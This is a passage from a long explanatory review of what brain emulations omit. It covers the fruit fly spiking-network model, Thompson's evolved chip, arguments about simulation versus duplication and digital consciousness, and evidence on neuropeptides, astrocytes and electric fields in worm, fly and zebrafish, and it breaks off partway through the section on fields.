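# What brain emulations leave out and what no digital emulation could capture

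## Two different claims about what a brain emulation leaves out

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain's states and behaviour unfold. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide pursue brain emulation directly. The report is a technical survey, and its preface sets aside consciousness and whether a personality would survive the copying. Arguments about emulation often mix those questions with the technical ones.

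Many models in this field are spiking-network models, which treat neurons as units that sum their inputs and send brief pulses to one another through fixed connections. A common criticism is that a real brain has much else in it, including glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons, and neuromodulators, chemicals such as noradrenaline that spread beyond single synapses (the junctions between neurons) and change how neurons respond. Brain activity also generates electric fields. The criticism can mean either that today's models omit a cause that a better model could include, or that no computation could stand in for what is missing. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, Johnjoe McFadden (2025) makes the second kind of claim about consciousness, whose substrate he identifies with the brain's electromagnetic field.

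### What a spiking-network model contains

A model of the fruit fly's central brain shows how much, and how little, goes into such a network. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a wiring diagram of 127,400 neurons, which other researchers had reconstructed from electron microscope images. Each neuron in the model obeys the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule:

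dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and g is the input that has recently arrived from other neurons. Input makes v climb towards V_rest + g, and without input v leaks back to rest. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, and v drops back to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

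A pulse from an upstream neuron adds a fixed amount, the weight w, to the downstream neuron's g after 1.8 milliseconds, and g then decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The weight is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, positive if the upstream neuron excites and negative if it inhibits. With these values, one pulse must reach a resting neuron through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once to make it fire. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 figure, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

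This simple model does surprisingly well. Of the 164 predictions that the team could check against living flies, 91% held, or 84% after excluding one large screen in which most cell types had no effect on MN9. The model's success depended on its wiring. When the team shuffled the weights at random, sugar input activated MN9 in one simulation out of 100, compared with all 100 with the real weights. But the model is still some way from an emulation, since these tests covered feeding and grooming circuits in runs of one simulated second, and Shiu and colleagues do not trust its absolute firing rates.

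The model leaves out neuron shapes, differences between types of receptor, gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells, which are not visible in the microscope images), neuropeptides and the animal's internal states. It treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory cells. Every neuron is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting an idle neuron changes nothing. The equations also have no term for glia or electric fields.

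### An omitted cause, or something no computation supplies

Most items on that list are candidates for what this report calls an omitted cause, which is something that affects brain activity and is missing from a given model, but that a better model could include. Modelers can add a missing neuropeptide with more equations, using a variable for its concentration, a rule for its release and decay, and a term for its effect on the receiving cell. They can also add equations for ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field made by active neurons influences other neurons without a synapse.

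A different claim is that no computation could stand in for the missing thing. People hold it for two unrelated reasons. One is that no algorithm can reproduce what some brain process does, however much computing power is available. If this non-computability claim is right, the emulation computes some values incorrectly. The other is that a mental property, nearly always consciousness, needs the physical thing itself, so computing that thing's effects is not enough. On this physical-presence claim, the emulation may compute every value correctly and still lack the property.

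Both claims differ from the complaint that the computation would take too much computing power, since a process that would take a planet-sized computer to model is still computable. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) treats the dependence of minds on their material as a practical matter of this kind. It leaves open how brain-like hardware must become before an artificial system matches the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. If the hardware had to be very brain-like, that would matter a great deal to engineers, but it would not show that other materials cannot achieve this combination at all.

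What these claims put at risk usually goes by the name of substrate independence, which covers three separate theses:

- Substrate independence of behaviour: a system of other material can do everything a brain does.
- Digital substrate independence of consciousness: a digital computer running the right computation would be conscious.
- Material independence of consciousness: some non-biological system, not necessarily a digital computer, could be conscious.

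An omitted cause threatens none of the three. It shows that a model is incomplete, and the price of completing it may be high.

If a brain process that steers action is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can reproduce it, then no digital computer could do everything a brain does. A machine made of some other material might still do so by using the same physics, so the general behavioural thesis could still be true unless the critic adds that only brain tissue has the process. If consciousness also depends on the process, then the digital substrate independence of consciousness is false too.

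A physical-presence claim denies that the digital computer would be conscious, but implies nothing about how it would behave. Whether the claim also rules out material independence depends on what must be physically present. If consciousness requires an electromagnetic field, a machine might well generate one, and McFadden proposes hybrid computers that would process information in fields and might be conscious. Requiring living tissue would rule out material independence too.

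### Prediction error as a test

When a model omits a cause, it makes wrong predictions, and the errors shrink when someone adds the cause. One example from the fly model is a cell type named Usnea. In the simulation, Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fly to extend its proboscis, the feeding organ, but in living flies, switching the cells on or off had strong effects. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through a neuropeptide, so they suppressed in those cells a gene that flies need for processing neuropeptides. This had the same effect as silencing the cells, so a missing neuropeptide plausibly explains the model's error. They did not add the peptide to the equations, so whether that would remove the error remains untested.

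An added cause should shrink the error more than retuning the old model would. Tuning alone can change accuracy by several points. Accuracy fell from 91% to 85% when the team lowered their one tuned constant by 30%, and to 88% when they raised it by 30%. The improvement should also appear on fresh data, since any new term with adjustable constants can improve the fit to the data used to set them. Even then, a small error on one task is weak evidence of a small error on others, because a cause that hardly matters for one second of feeding may matter for sleep or learning.

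A physical-presence claim predicts no error in behaviour. The finished emulation would move, speak and describe its experiences just as the original would have, but the critic would hold that the descriptions were false. No behavioural test can settle that. Some theories make both kinds of claim about the same thing, so the two claims need to be separated. McFadden holds that the brain's electromagnetic field influences when neurons fire, so a model without the field should mispredict behaviour, and experiments can check this. Such experiments do not test his further view that the field must be physically present.

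If the brain does something non-computable, a digital emulation will make errors that no added equation can remove. In practice, these errors would look the same as errors from a cause nobody has found yet, so persistent failure alone is weak evidence of non-computability. Defenders of the claim also need a mathematical argument.

### Thompson's evolved chip

An experiment in electronics shows the difference without involving intuitions about minds. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip that software can rewire (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, presented in 1996 and published in 1997). The chip is a grid of cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set the operations and connections of the cells in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. The circuit had to distinguish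 a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or external timing components, and each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of 0.1 and 1 millisecond. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, scored its output, and bred the next generation from the better ones with occasional mutations. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit did it with no visible errors.

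Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every wired path that could affect the output and found that about half the cells were on none of them. Next he froze cells at constant values, keeping each freeze only if performance held up, until 32 cells were left that had to stay active. Several of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing some of them caused slight faults, such as stray pulses, but freezing one, whose output was connected to nothing, severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

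The circuit diagram is a wrong model of this device. It represents cells as logic gates that affect one another only along wires, so it implies that freezing an unconnected cell changes nothing. It also leaves out temperature. The real circuit worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but outside that range its output for one of the tones began to flicker. The diagram therefore omits causes, by the test of prediction error.

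Thompson wrote that designing such a circuit on paper would take coupled differential equations for the electronic and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, which is a claim about how much work a model would require. Engineers who later analysed the circuit tried a simpler approach. They simulated it with a range of signal delays and stray capacitances, and they rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart. They found that the unconnected cells sat beside the paths of delicately timed signals, and that altering the delays of those signals in simulation had much the same effect as freezing the cells. They could not explain the core of the timing mechanism, but guessed that it depended on some unknown capacitance charging slowly. Adding detail therefore accounted for one error but left another. Nothing in ordinary chip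 physics suggests that the unexplained part is uncomputable, though the failed simulations alone cannot rule that out.

If someone wrote the full model and ran it on a computer, the modelled wires would carry no current and there would be no field between the modelled cells. The computer would have its own currents and fields, arranged quite differently. This doesn't matter for sorting tones, because a computer that produced the right answer fast enough could drive the output pin just as well. A sceptic might insist that real tone discrimination requires the coupling between the cells, and no measurement at the pin would refute this. Most people would find the objection pointless, since telling tones apart seems to involve nothing beyond giving the right output. The two sides of the consciousness debate disagree about whether the same is true of consciousness.

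Thompson attributed the circuit's design to how it was selected. Human designers restrict how parts interact so that they can understand the whole, while his procedure selected only for overall performance. Natural selection did not require brains to be understandable either, which is some reason to expect that their parts also influence each other outside the wiring. This doesn't show which of these influences matter or how much, and the success of the fly model suggests that the wiring accounts for much of the brain's performance on certain tasks.

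### Simulating and duplicating

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Johannes Brinz (2026) distinguishes simulating a system from duplicating it. He takes a scientific model to be a mathematical structure together with an interpretation, which specifies the measurable property that each variable stands for and the causal process that each rule describes. A system simulates a target, relative to a model of it, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. Duplication also requires that the mapping be one-to-one and preserve structure, that the properties be the ones the interpretation specifies, and that the specified causal processes govern the system.

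His example is a forest fire on a grid. Each square holds an unburned tree, a burning tree or nothing, and burning trees ignite their neighbours and then leave empty ground. A laptop can simulate this by representing each square with a pair of capacitors, each charged or uncharged. Students might instead put candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them according to the rules. The candles really burn, but this is still not a duplicate because the students spread the fire by hand. Matches set close enough to light one another are a duplicate because heat spreads the fire.

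Brinz applies the same standard to a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which had a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. By that standard, the cluster of 60 processors that ran the model simulated the neurons rather than duplicating them. A duplicate would need physical parts with the capacitance, voltage and current of neurons, driven by the movement of ions, and synapse-like parts that respond to dopamine. Brinz also considers a looser standard, which requires a system to duplicate only the brain's computation and lets any physical property represent a variable. A digital machine doesn't meet this standard either, because it typically stores a number as a pattern across 32 capacitors, and nothing measurable in the memory doubles when a simulated neuron's activation doubles. Some neuromorphic chips, whose hardware imitates neurons and synapses, could meet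 the looser standard for small networks because they store the strength of each connection as an electrical resistance.

One could object that "representing the value 0.93" might be a higher-level property of the memory, as temperature is of a gas. Brinz replies that the order from colder to hotter is the same whatever scale people use, whereas the same capacitors would represent a different number under a different coding scheme. This is a fair defence of his definition, but it does not establish that consciousness requires a duplicate. Brinz does not claim that it does, and he suggests that duplicating the computation may be enough for many cognitive faculties.

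In these terms, a physical-presence claim holds that some mental property belongs only to duplicates. Since duplication is relative to a model, anyone making the claim has to specify which properties and processes the duplicate must share with a brain. The definitions also show that a copy built in hardware can still omit causes. When Thompson loaded his evolved configuration into a different region of the same chip, the copy had the same cells and connections as the original circuit diagram, but the best circuit's score fell by about 7%.

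### Levels and degrees of objection

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines along two scales. The first has three levels, adapted from the vision scientist David Marr. Level 1 objections concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, level 2 objections concern the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, and level 3 objections concern the physical structure that carries out the algorithm.

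The second scale measures an objection's force, meaning how much it would rule out if it were correct. Degree 1 objections challenge computational functionalism, the view that having the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness, but leave it possible that digital machines are conscious. A degree 2 objection, if correct, would mean that realising the right structure digitally faces serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection would mean that it is impossible. The scale does not measure how good an objection is, and the four authors disagree with one another about that.

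Campero and colleagues place the claim that consciousness is non-computable at level 1, degree 3, and the claim that it is computable but would take an infeasible amount of computation at level 1, degree 2. They place McFadden's electromagnetic field theory at level 3, degree 3, and appeals to the complexity of biological organisation at level 3, degree 2. The view that consciousness needs analog processing, which uses continuously varying physical quantities, is at level 2, degree 3. They point out that this view would still allow conscious neuromorphic machines, so it contradicts digital substrate independence but not material independence.

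The two scales separate the question of whether computational functionalism is true from the question of whether a digital computer could be conscious. Someone can accept computational functionalism but deny that a digital computer could be conscious, because they think the relevant computation is analog. It is also possible to reject functionalism and allow conscious digital computers, provided that their hardware meets certain non-computational conditions. The scheme does not cover behaviour for its own sake, since even level 1 concerns the abilities that consciousness is supposed to require, so behaviour has to be assessed separately by the test of prediction error.

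Where a criticism of spiking-network models falls on these scales depends on what the critic means. Campero and colleagues discuss such criticism as opposition to the "Neuron Doctrine", the view that neurons' pulses are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition. A critic may mean that the brain's chemistry matters for consciousness (level 3), that the processing has to be analog (level 2), or that the computation is too complex for any digital system to finish in a reasonable time (level 1). But the critic may only mean that the right algorithm includes more than pulses, which calls for a better model but is not an objection to digital consciousness.

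## Neuromodulators and astrocytes missing from models of worm, fly and fish brains

How much a model loses by leaving out chemical signals and glia depends on the animal and what it is doing. The best evidence comes from three species with nervous systems small enough to map or record almost whole: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. These signals include monoamines, such as noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The glia that matter most here are astrocytes, cells that surround synapses and signal slowly, mainly through changes in internal calcium.

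### Worm: responses that the wiring does not predict

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 2,300 synaptic connections, and was the first animal to have its complete wiring diagram mapped. If wiring alone were enough to predict neural activity in any animal, it should be enough in this worm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) by activating neurons one at a time and observing how other neurons in the head responded.

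The researchers bred worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein system, which let a focused laser activate a single cell. The neurons also carried an indicator that brightens when calcium rises, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds, the researchers stimulated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (6%) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. Many of the others passed neither this test nor a test for a reliable lack of response, so 6% is a lower bound.

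A signal may pass through several neurons between two cells, so the number of synapses directly connecting them is not a fair prediction of how one affects the other. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took synaptic strengths from electron microscope data, estimated from gene expression whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and took the remaining constants from earlier worm models. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But across all pairs, the best-fitting line through the origin had an R² below zero, meaning it predicted the measured responses worse than guessing the average for every pair.

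To test whether the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths, the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor.

They then tested 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These mutants lack a protein that helps release neuropeptides and monoamines, which neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Ordinary synaptic transmission uses different packets. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants than in normal worms, and the responses fitted the wiring-based simulation better, though still poorly. The chemicals missing from the model therefore seem to explain part of its error. Wrong assumptions about timing or changes in the worm's internal state might explain the rest. The mutants lack the protein throughout life, so altered development might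 also account for some of the difference between them and normal worms.

The clearest case is a neuron named RID, whose few outgoing synapses are all weak. The simulation predicted that activating RID would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants the responses shrank or vanished. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

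A search of the whole data set found 53 pairs of neurons that responded reliably in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in mutants. In these pairs the signal may travel entirely outside synapses. It was about as fast as signals between other pairs, sometimes arriving in under a second. Models have to include peptides that act this quickly in their moment-to-moment dynamics rather than treat them as a fixed background, although neuroscientists have usually thought of peptides as slow influences on how excitable a neuron is. Randi and colleagues caution that the worm's small size may make such fast signalling possible, and that diffusion could be slower or weaker in a mammal's brain. Their worms were also immobilised, and the strain moved much less than normal worms even when free.

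In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped where peptide signals could travel between the worm's neurons. From a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, they kept 92 gene pairs in which the peptide activates the receptor at a low concentration, then combined these with data on which genes each neuron expresses. In their map, one neuron connects to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes its receptor, and both have fibres in the same nerve bundle. A looser version relaxes the last condition, requiring only that their fibres lie in the same region of the body.

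The stricter map contains 34% of all possible connections and the looser one 44%, compared with 2.5% for synapses. For the worm's 302 neurons, the stricter map has roughly 31,000 peptide links, and only about 5% of the pairs they join also have a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system in this map. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a nearly separate network in the wiring diagram, but every type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its peptide links from outside the pharynx. 18 different peptide-receptor pairs connect the cell types AVD and PQR.

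This map shows only which neurons could signal to each other through peptides. It has no release rates or delays, and it doesn't record what a peptide does to the cell that receives it. Many of the links may be slow, weak or active only in certain states, which would help to explain why so few pairs responded in the stimulation experiments. The two studies do show some independent agreement, though. The expression data put AVD among the 25 best-connected neurons in the peptide network, and AVD also appeared often among the 53 pairs that seem to communicate outside synapses.

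Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from their recordings. For each connected pair, they fitted a kernel, a function that converts the stimulated neuron's activity over time into the responding neuron's activity. When driven by six well-chosen neurons, this simulation predicted which neurons rise and fall together in an unstimulated worm better than the wiring-based model did. Each kernel combines the effect of peptides with the effects of every other route between the two cells, and no variable represents peptides separately.

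Modellers can try to reproduce the same recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement, stimulates them one at a time, and compares the results with the measured map. A match would support the model's overall pattern of influence between cells, but would not by itself show how much of that influence travels through synapses and how much through peptides.

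### Fly: good predictions within one internal state

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues omits the same kinds of signal, yet most of its testable predictions about feeding and grooming held. In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the flies lifted the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would cause lifting, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but this is less impressive than it sounds because answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. A fairer measure is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that caused lifting.

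Other predictions were less likely to be right by chance. Earlier research had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, though less completely than bitter-sensing neurons do. In living flies, activating Ir94e neurons reduced proboscis extension towards a weak sugar solution but did not stop it for a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped it even for the strong solution.

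In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons from the antenna connect directly to the same interneuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite it, although the synapse counts alone might suggest that both would. Calcium imaging results matched the prediction. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's effect, and silencing them allowed that group to excite the interneuron. The team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

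Leaving out neuromodulators did little harm, perhaps partly because few cells in these circuits release monoamines. Of the 613 neurons that responded in the main taste simulations, only about 5% probably use serotonin, dopamine or octopamine (this count excludes neuropeptides). The experimenters also kept the flies in a dry chamber for three hours before the water-drinking tests, so that all of them were thirsty. The model has no variable for thirst or hunger, but this omission mattered little because the experiment held these states roughly constant.

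A real fly's response to food changes as it eats. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, an experimental study, showed that the same circuit combines taste with internal state. Hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and on some of the cells they contact. A modeller could imitate hunger by manually raising the activity of the simulated sugar neurons, but the simulation would not generate that state itself. Without this adjustment, the simulated fly would respond identically to its first and hundredth drops of sugar. It also cannot learn that a smell predicts sugar, because its connection strengths never change.

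Adding background activity might fix one of the model's errors without adding neuromodulators or any other new kind of signal. The model wrongly predicted that an inhibitory cell type called Phantom would have no effect on the feeding motor neuron MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell, which normally restrains a third cell that drives MN9. The model's neurons are silent when idle, so there is no inhibition of the third cell for Phantom to remove.

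Astrocytes raise a different problem, best known from fly larvae. *More Than Mortar*, a review of glial biology, describes a pathway in which neurons release octopamine and tyramine, the insect counterparts of noradrenaline. These raise calcium in astrocytes, which then release a substance, possibly ATP, that leads to the inhibition of nearby dopamine neurons. Larvae need this pathway to follow smells and to react normally when startled. According to *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*, another review, it is not known how calcium would trigger the release.

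The adult brain model does not include the larval nerve cord, so this pathway is not one of its failed predictions. However, the model cannot represent this kind of behaviour. Its octopamine neurons only excite their synaptic partners, and its equations do not allow octopamine to inhibit a dopamine neuron through a non-neuronal cell.

The same simple model has still been useful beyond feeding. Shiu and colleagues report that another team, Sapkal and colleagues, activated its walking and sugar-sensing neurons together and correctly identified cells that regulate walking. The model's omissions seem to matter little for finding a fast route through the wiring, but they would prevent it from predicting what a fly will do over an afternoon.

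### Fish: astrocytes that stop futile swimming

A larval zebrafish swims in the direction the scene below it moves, which helps it hold its place in a current. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) placed fish in a virtual reality where the scene normally moved backwards when the fish swam. When the experimenters switched this feedback off, so that swimming appeared to achieve nothing, the fish first struggled harder, then gave up and stayed still for tens of seconds.

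The team used a light-sheet microscope to record most of the brain's neurons and radial astrocytes (the fish's closest equivalent of mammalian astrocytes). Failed swims activated a group of noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain, known as NE-MO, and calcium built up in the astrocytes as the failures continued. The "accumulating evidence" in the title refers to this build-up, which also helped make the fish give up. Janelia, the research campus where the team worked, reported at the time that normal fish rarely pause, but fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive.

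Mu and colleagues did not know how the astrocytes stopped the neurons that control swimming. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, filled in the route:

1. Failed swims make NE-MO neurons fire and release noradrenaline.
2. Noradrenaline activates α1 receptors on the astrocytes, and their internal calcium rises.
3. The astrocytes release ATP, a molecule better known as the cell's energy supply, into the space around them.
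4. Two enzymes on cell surfaces, Cd39 and Cd73, convert the ATP into adenosine.
5. Adenosine activates A2B receptors on neurons, which increases activity in a region called L-MO, and inhibitory neurons there suppress swimming.

The team tested the route by interfering with it at different points.

| Intervention | Fish (treated, control) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block α1 receptors | 14, 16 | Less time passive, struggling unchanged |
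| Block β receptors, another type that responds to noradrenaline | 15, 16 | Weaker struggling, no significant change in time passive |
| Release extra ATP with a flash of ultraviolet light | 10, 9 | Fish gave up sooner |
| Block Cd73 | 16, 16 | Less time passive |
| Inhibit Cd39 while activating astrocytes with light | 7, 9 | Fish gave up later |
| Block A2B receptors | 17, 19 | Less time passive |

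The first two rows show that noradrenaline drives the early struggle through β receptors and the later surrender mainly through α1 receptors on astrocytes. A model that gave noradrenaline a single effect, such as making neurons more excitable, could reproduce the struggle but not the surrender.

Drugs dissolved in the water reach every cell, so their effects alone cannot prove that astrocytes are responsible. Chen and colleagues also bred fish in which only the astrocytes made a pump that removes calcium. In these fish, futile swimming released less ATP, and the fish stayed passive for less time. When the researchers activated astrocytes while a drug prevented neurons from firing, ATP still rose, so the ATP does not seem to come from neurons.

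The last step is the least certain. Neurons close to L-MO express the gene for the A2B receptor. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, weakened L-MO's response to struggling but did not abolish it, so either the block was incomplete or L-MO receives another signal. The team artificially activated astrocytes across large parts of the brain, so other regions could have contributed to the effect.

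*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, found a very similar route in mice. The researchers used slices of hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where noradrenaline weakens the synapses between two groups of neurons. Researchers had long assumed that noradrenaline does this by acting on the neurons. But when Lefton and colleagues deleted the relevant receptor from most of the neurons, noradrenaline still weakened the synapses. When they deleted it from astrocytes instead, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared in mice that lack Cd73, even though applying adenosine directly still weakened their synapses.

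A modeller following the old account could have written an equation in which noradrenaline acts on neurons and weakens their synapses. The equation might have fitted the original recordings well, but it would have failed to predict the results of either deletion. The modeller also couldn't copy the fish pathway unchanged into a model of a mouse. In the fish, adenosine acts through A2B receptors to increase the activity of inhibitory cells, whereas in the mouse it acts on A1 receptors at the ends of the neurons that send the signal and reduces their output.

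Leaving out this system affects more than the modeling of futile swimming. In the 2026 zebrafish study *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, destroying the same NE-MO neurons reduced the responses of many astrocytes and neurons to low oxygen. Stimulating NE-MO for 60 seconds changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does.

### Writing the signals as equations

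None of this chemistry is difficult to express mathematically, at least in outline. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, describe a network of neurons, synapses and a single astrocyte with three linked equations:

τ_n dx_i/dt = −λx_i + Σ_j g(s_ij) φ(x_j) + b_i

τ_s ds_ij/dt = −αs_ij + f(x_i, x_j, p_ij) + c_ij

τ_p dp_ij/dt = −γp_ij + Σ_kl T_ijkl ψ(p_kl) + κ(s_ij) + d_ij

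The first equation gives the voltage x_i of neuron i, which decays at a rate set by λ. The voltage also rises or falls with the firing rates φ(x_j) of other neurons, each multiplied by a synaptic strength g(s_ij). That strength is fixed in the fly model, but here the second equation makes it change with the activity of the two neurons and with p_ij, the calcium in the astrocyte branch that wraps around their synapse.

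The third equation describes how that calcium changes. It leaks away at a rate set by γ, responds to the synapse through κ, and flows in from other branches of the same astrocyte. T_ijkl sets how strongly branch kl affects branch ij. The constants τ_n, τ_s and τ_p set the speed of each process, while b_i and c_ij are background inputs. The last term, d_ij, can represent a neuromodulator arriving from a distant part of the brain.

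Kozachkov and colleagues then worked out what such a network could do as a memory. They simplified the equations and made the interactions symmetrical, which guarantees that, under certain conditions, the network always settles into a stable state. Each stored memory is one of these states, and a partial or damaged version of a memory should settle into the complete one. To find the stable states, they solved the synapse and astrocyte equations for the point at which nothing changes and put the answer into the neuron equation:

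τ_n dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_jkl T_ijkl φ_j φ_k φ_l

Each term of the sum contains the firing rates of three other neurons, rather than one as in an ordinary network, because the astrocyte carries information between distant synapses. A network with N neurons and an astrocyte can then store a number of memories proportional to N³. It has about N² synapses and as many astrocyte branches, so its capacity per component grows in proportion to N. In an earlier design, which used extra neurons in place of an astrocyte, the capacity per component stayed constant as the network grew.

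The network reaches its full capacity only if every branch of the astrocyte directly influences every other branch. If each branch connects to only r others, the network stores roughly rN memories, which is no better than an ordinary memory network when r is small and fixed. It is unknown whether real astrocytes have such detailed internal connections. In simulations, the symmetrical network stored 25 small photographs and correctly retrieved the four shown as examples. A version without the symmetry learned to restore pictures with about 40% of their pixels hidden. Kozachkov and colleagues predict that hindering the movement of calcium inside astrocytes would impair recall, which could be tested directly in animals.

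So the model is a proposal about memory, and brains may not store anything this way. As an example of how to include astrocytes in a network, it works whether or not the proposal is right. The zebrafish pathway could take a similar form. A bare sketch needs a variable each for noradrenaline (NA), astrocyte calcium (Ca), ATP outside the cells, and adenosine (Ado):

dCa/dt = a·NA − Ca/τ₁

dATP/dt = b·Ca − k·ATP

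dAdo/dt = k·ATP − Ado/τ₂

The first line is a leaky sum, like the fly model's rule for a neuron's voltage. If τ₁ is several seconds instead of the fly model's 20 milliseconds, calcium from one failed swim is still present when the next one fails, so the total climbs. This is enough to accumulate evidence that swimming is futile. When adenosine has risen far enough, L-MO shuts swimming down.

Most of the interventions by Chen and colleagues correspond to changes in particular terms. Blocking α1 receptors lowers a, the calcium pump shortens τ₁, and inhibiting either enzyme lowers k. The ultraviolet flash adds ATP directly, without extra noradrenaline. Caffeine doesn't change the three equations but weakens the effect of adenosine on L-MO. The sketch therefore gives the right direction for each result, but this is a weak test because any chain with the same order of steps would too.

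A serious model would need measured constants and more realistic rates. For example, *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*, a 2026 review, notes that a steady background of noradrenaline makes astrocytes more responsive. The value of *a* should therefore depend on the recent level of noradrenaline, which requires another equation. Such additions increase the computation an emulation needs, but they are standard in models of chemical reactions.

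### Blocking a signal is not replacing it

Tests of an emulation have to include situations in which the missing signal changes. The fly experiments held hunger and thirst nearly constant, and testing a zebrafish model only while swimming worked normally might never reveal that it lacked astrocytes. A critic who objects that a model has no glia should also be able to name a behaviour that it gets wrong as a result. There is a good example for the zebrafish, but nobody has yet identified such an error for a fly extending its proboscis towards sugar.

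The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a computed signal could replace a chemical one. A drug that blocks adenosine receptors stops adenosine from binding to the cell, which also prevents everything that binding would cause. Someone who thinks that only the effects on other cells matter would expect the fish to keep swimming, and so would someone who thinks that adenosine itself is indispensable, so the result cannot decide between the two views.

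Chen and colleagues activated astrocytes with light instead of noradrenaline, and the fish still gave up. This suggests that the later steps do not depend on how the astrocytes became active. But the astrocytes were still living cells releasing real ATP, and no computer calculated how much they should release. The worm simulation built from kernels computed the combined effect of synapses and peptides and predicted activity fairly well, but it did not control a worm. A direct test would need a device that took over from the astrocytes, calculated their output from moment to moment, and drove the L-MO neurons accordingly.

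An emulation of the whole fish would not need such a device, because the neurons receiving the signal would be simulated too. It would need equations accurate enough to make the simulated fish stop at the right time. Nothing in the worm, fly or fish results suggests that such equations are impossible. The steps involved are release, diffusion, binding and enzymatic conversion, which chemists routinely describe with rate equations. Some philosophers suspect that brain chemistry itself may be necessary for consciousness, but that is a physical-presence claim, which these experiments do not test.

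## Electric fields between neurons as a cause that a model can include

The worm, fly and fish models leave out signals carried by molecules that travel from cell to cell. The fly model also leaves out ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence each other through electric fields. Neuroscientists have usually treated these fields as a by-product of brain activity, useful for recording it but too weak to change it. Experiments on slices of brain tissue show that fields of natural strength can alter the timing of neurons' firing, though it is less clear how much they do so in a working brain.

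### How one neuron's current shifts another's voltage

When channels open in a neuron's membrane, charged atoms flow in at that spot, and an equal current leaves the cell elsewhere. The current returns through the salty fluid between cells. Because this fluid has resistance, the current creates small differences in electric potential from place to place. The electric field is the rate at which the potential changes with distance.

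A change in the field crosses the brain in a tiny fraction of a millisecond, much faster than neurons change, so modellers can treat the field as fully settled at every moment. This is the quasi-static approximation, and it gives a simple formula for the potential φ at any point:

φ = (1/4πσ) × Σ_n I_n / r_n

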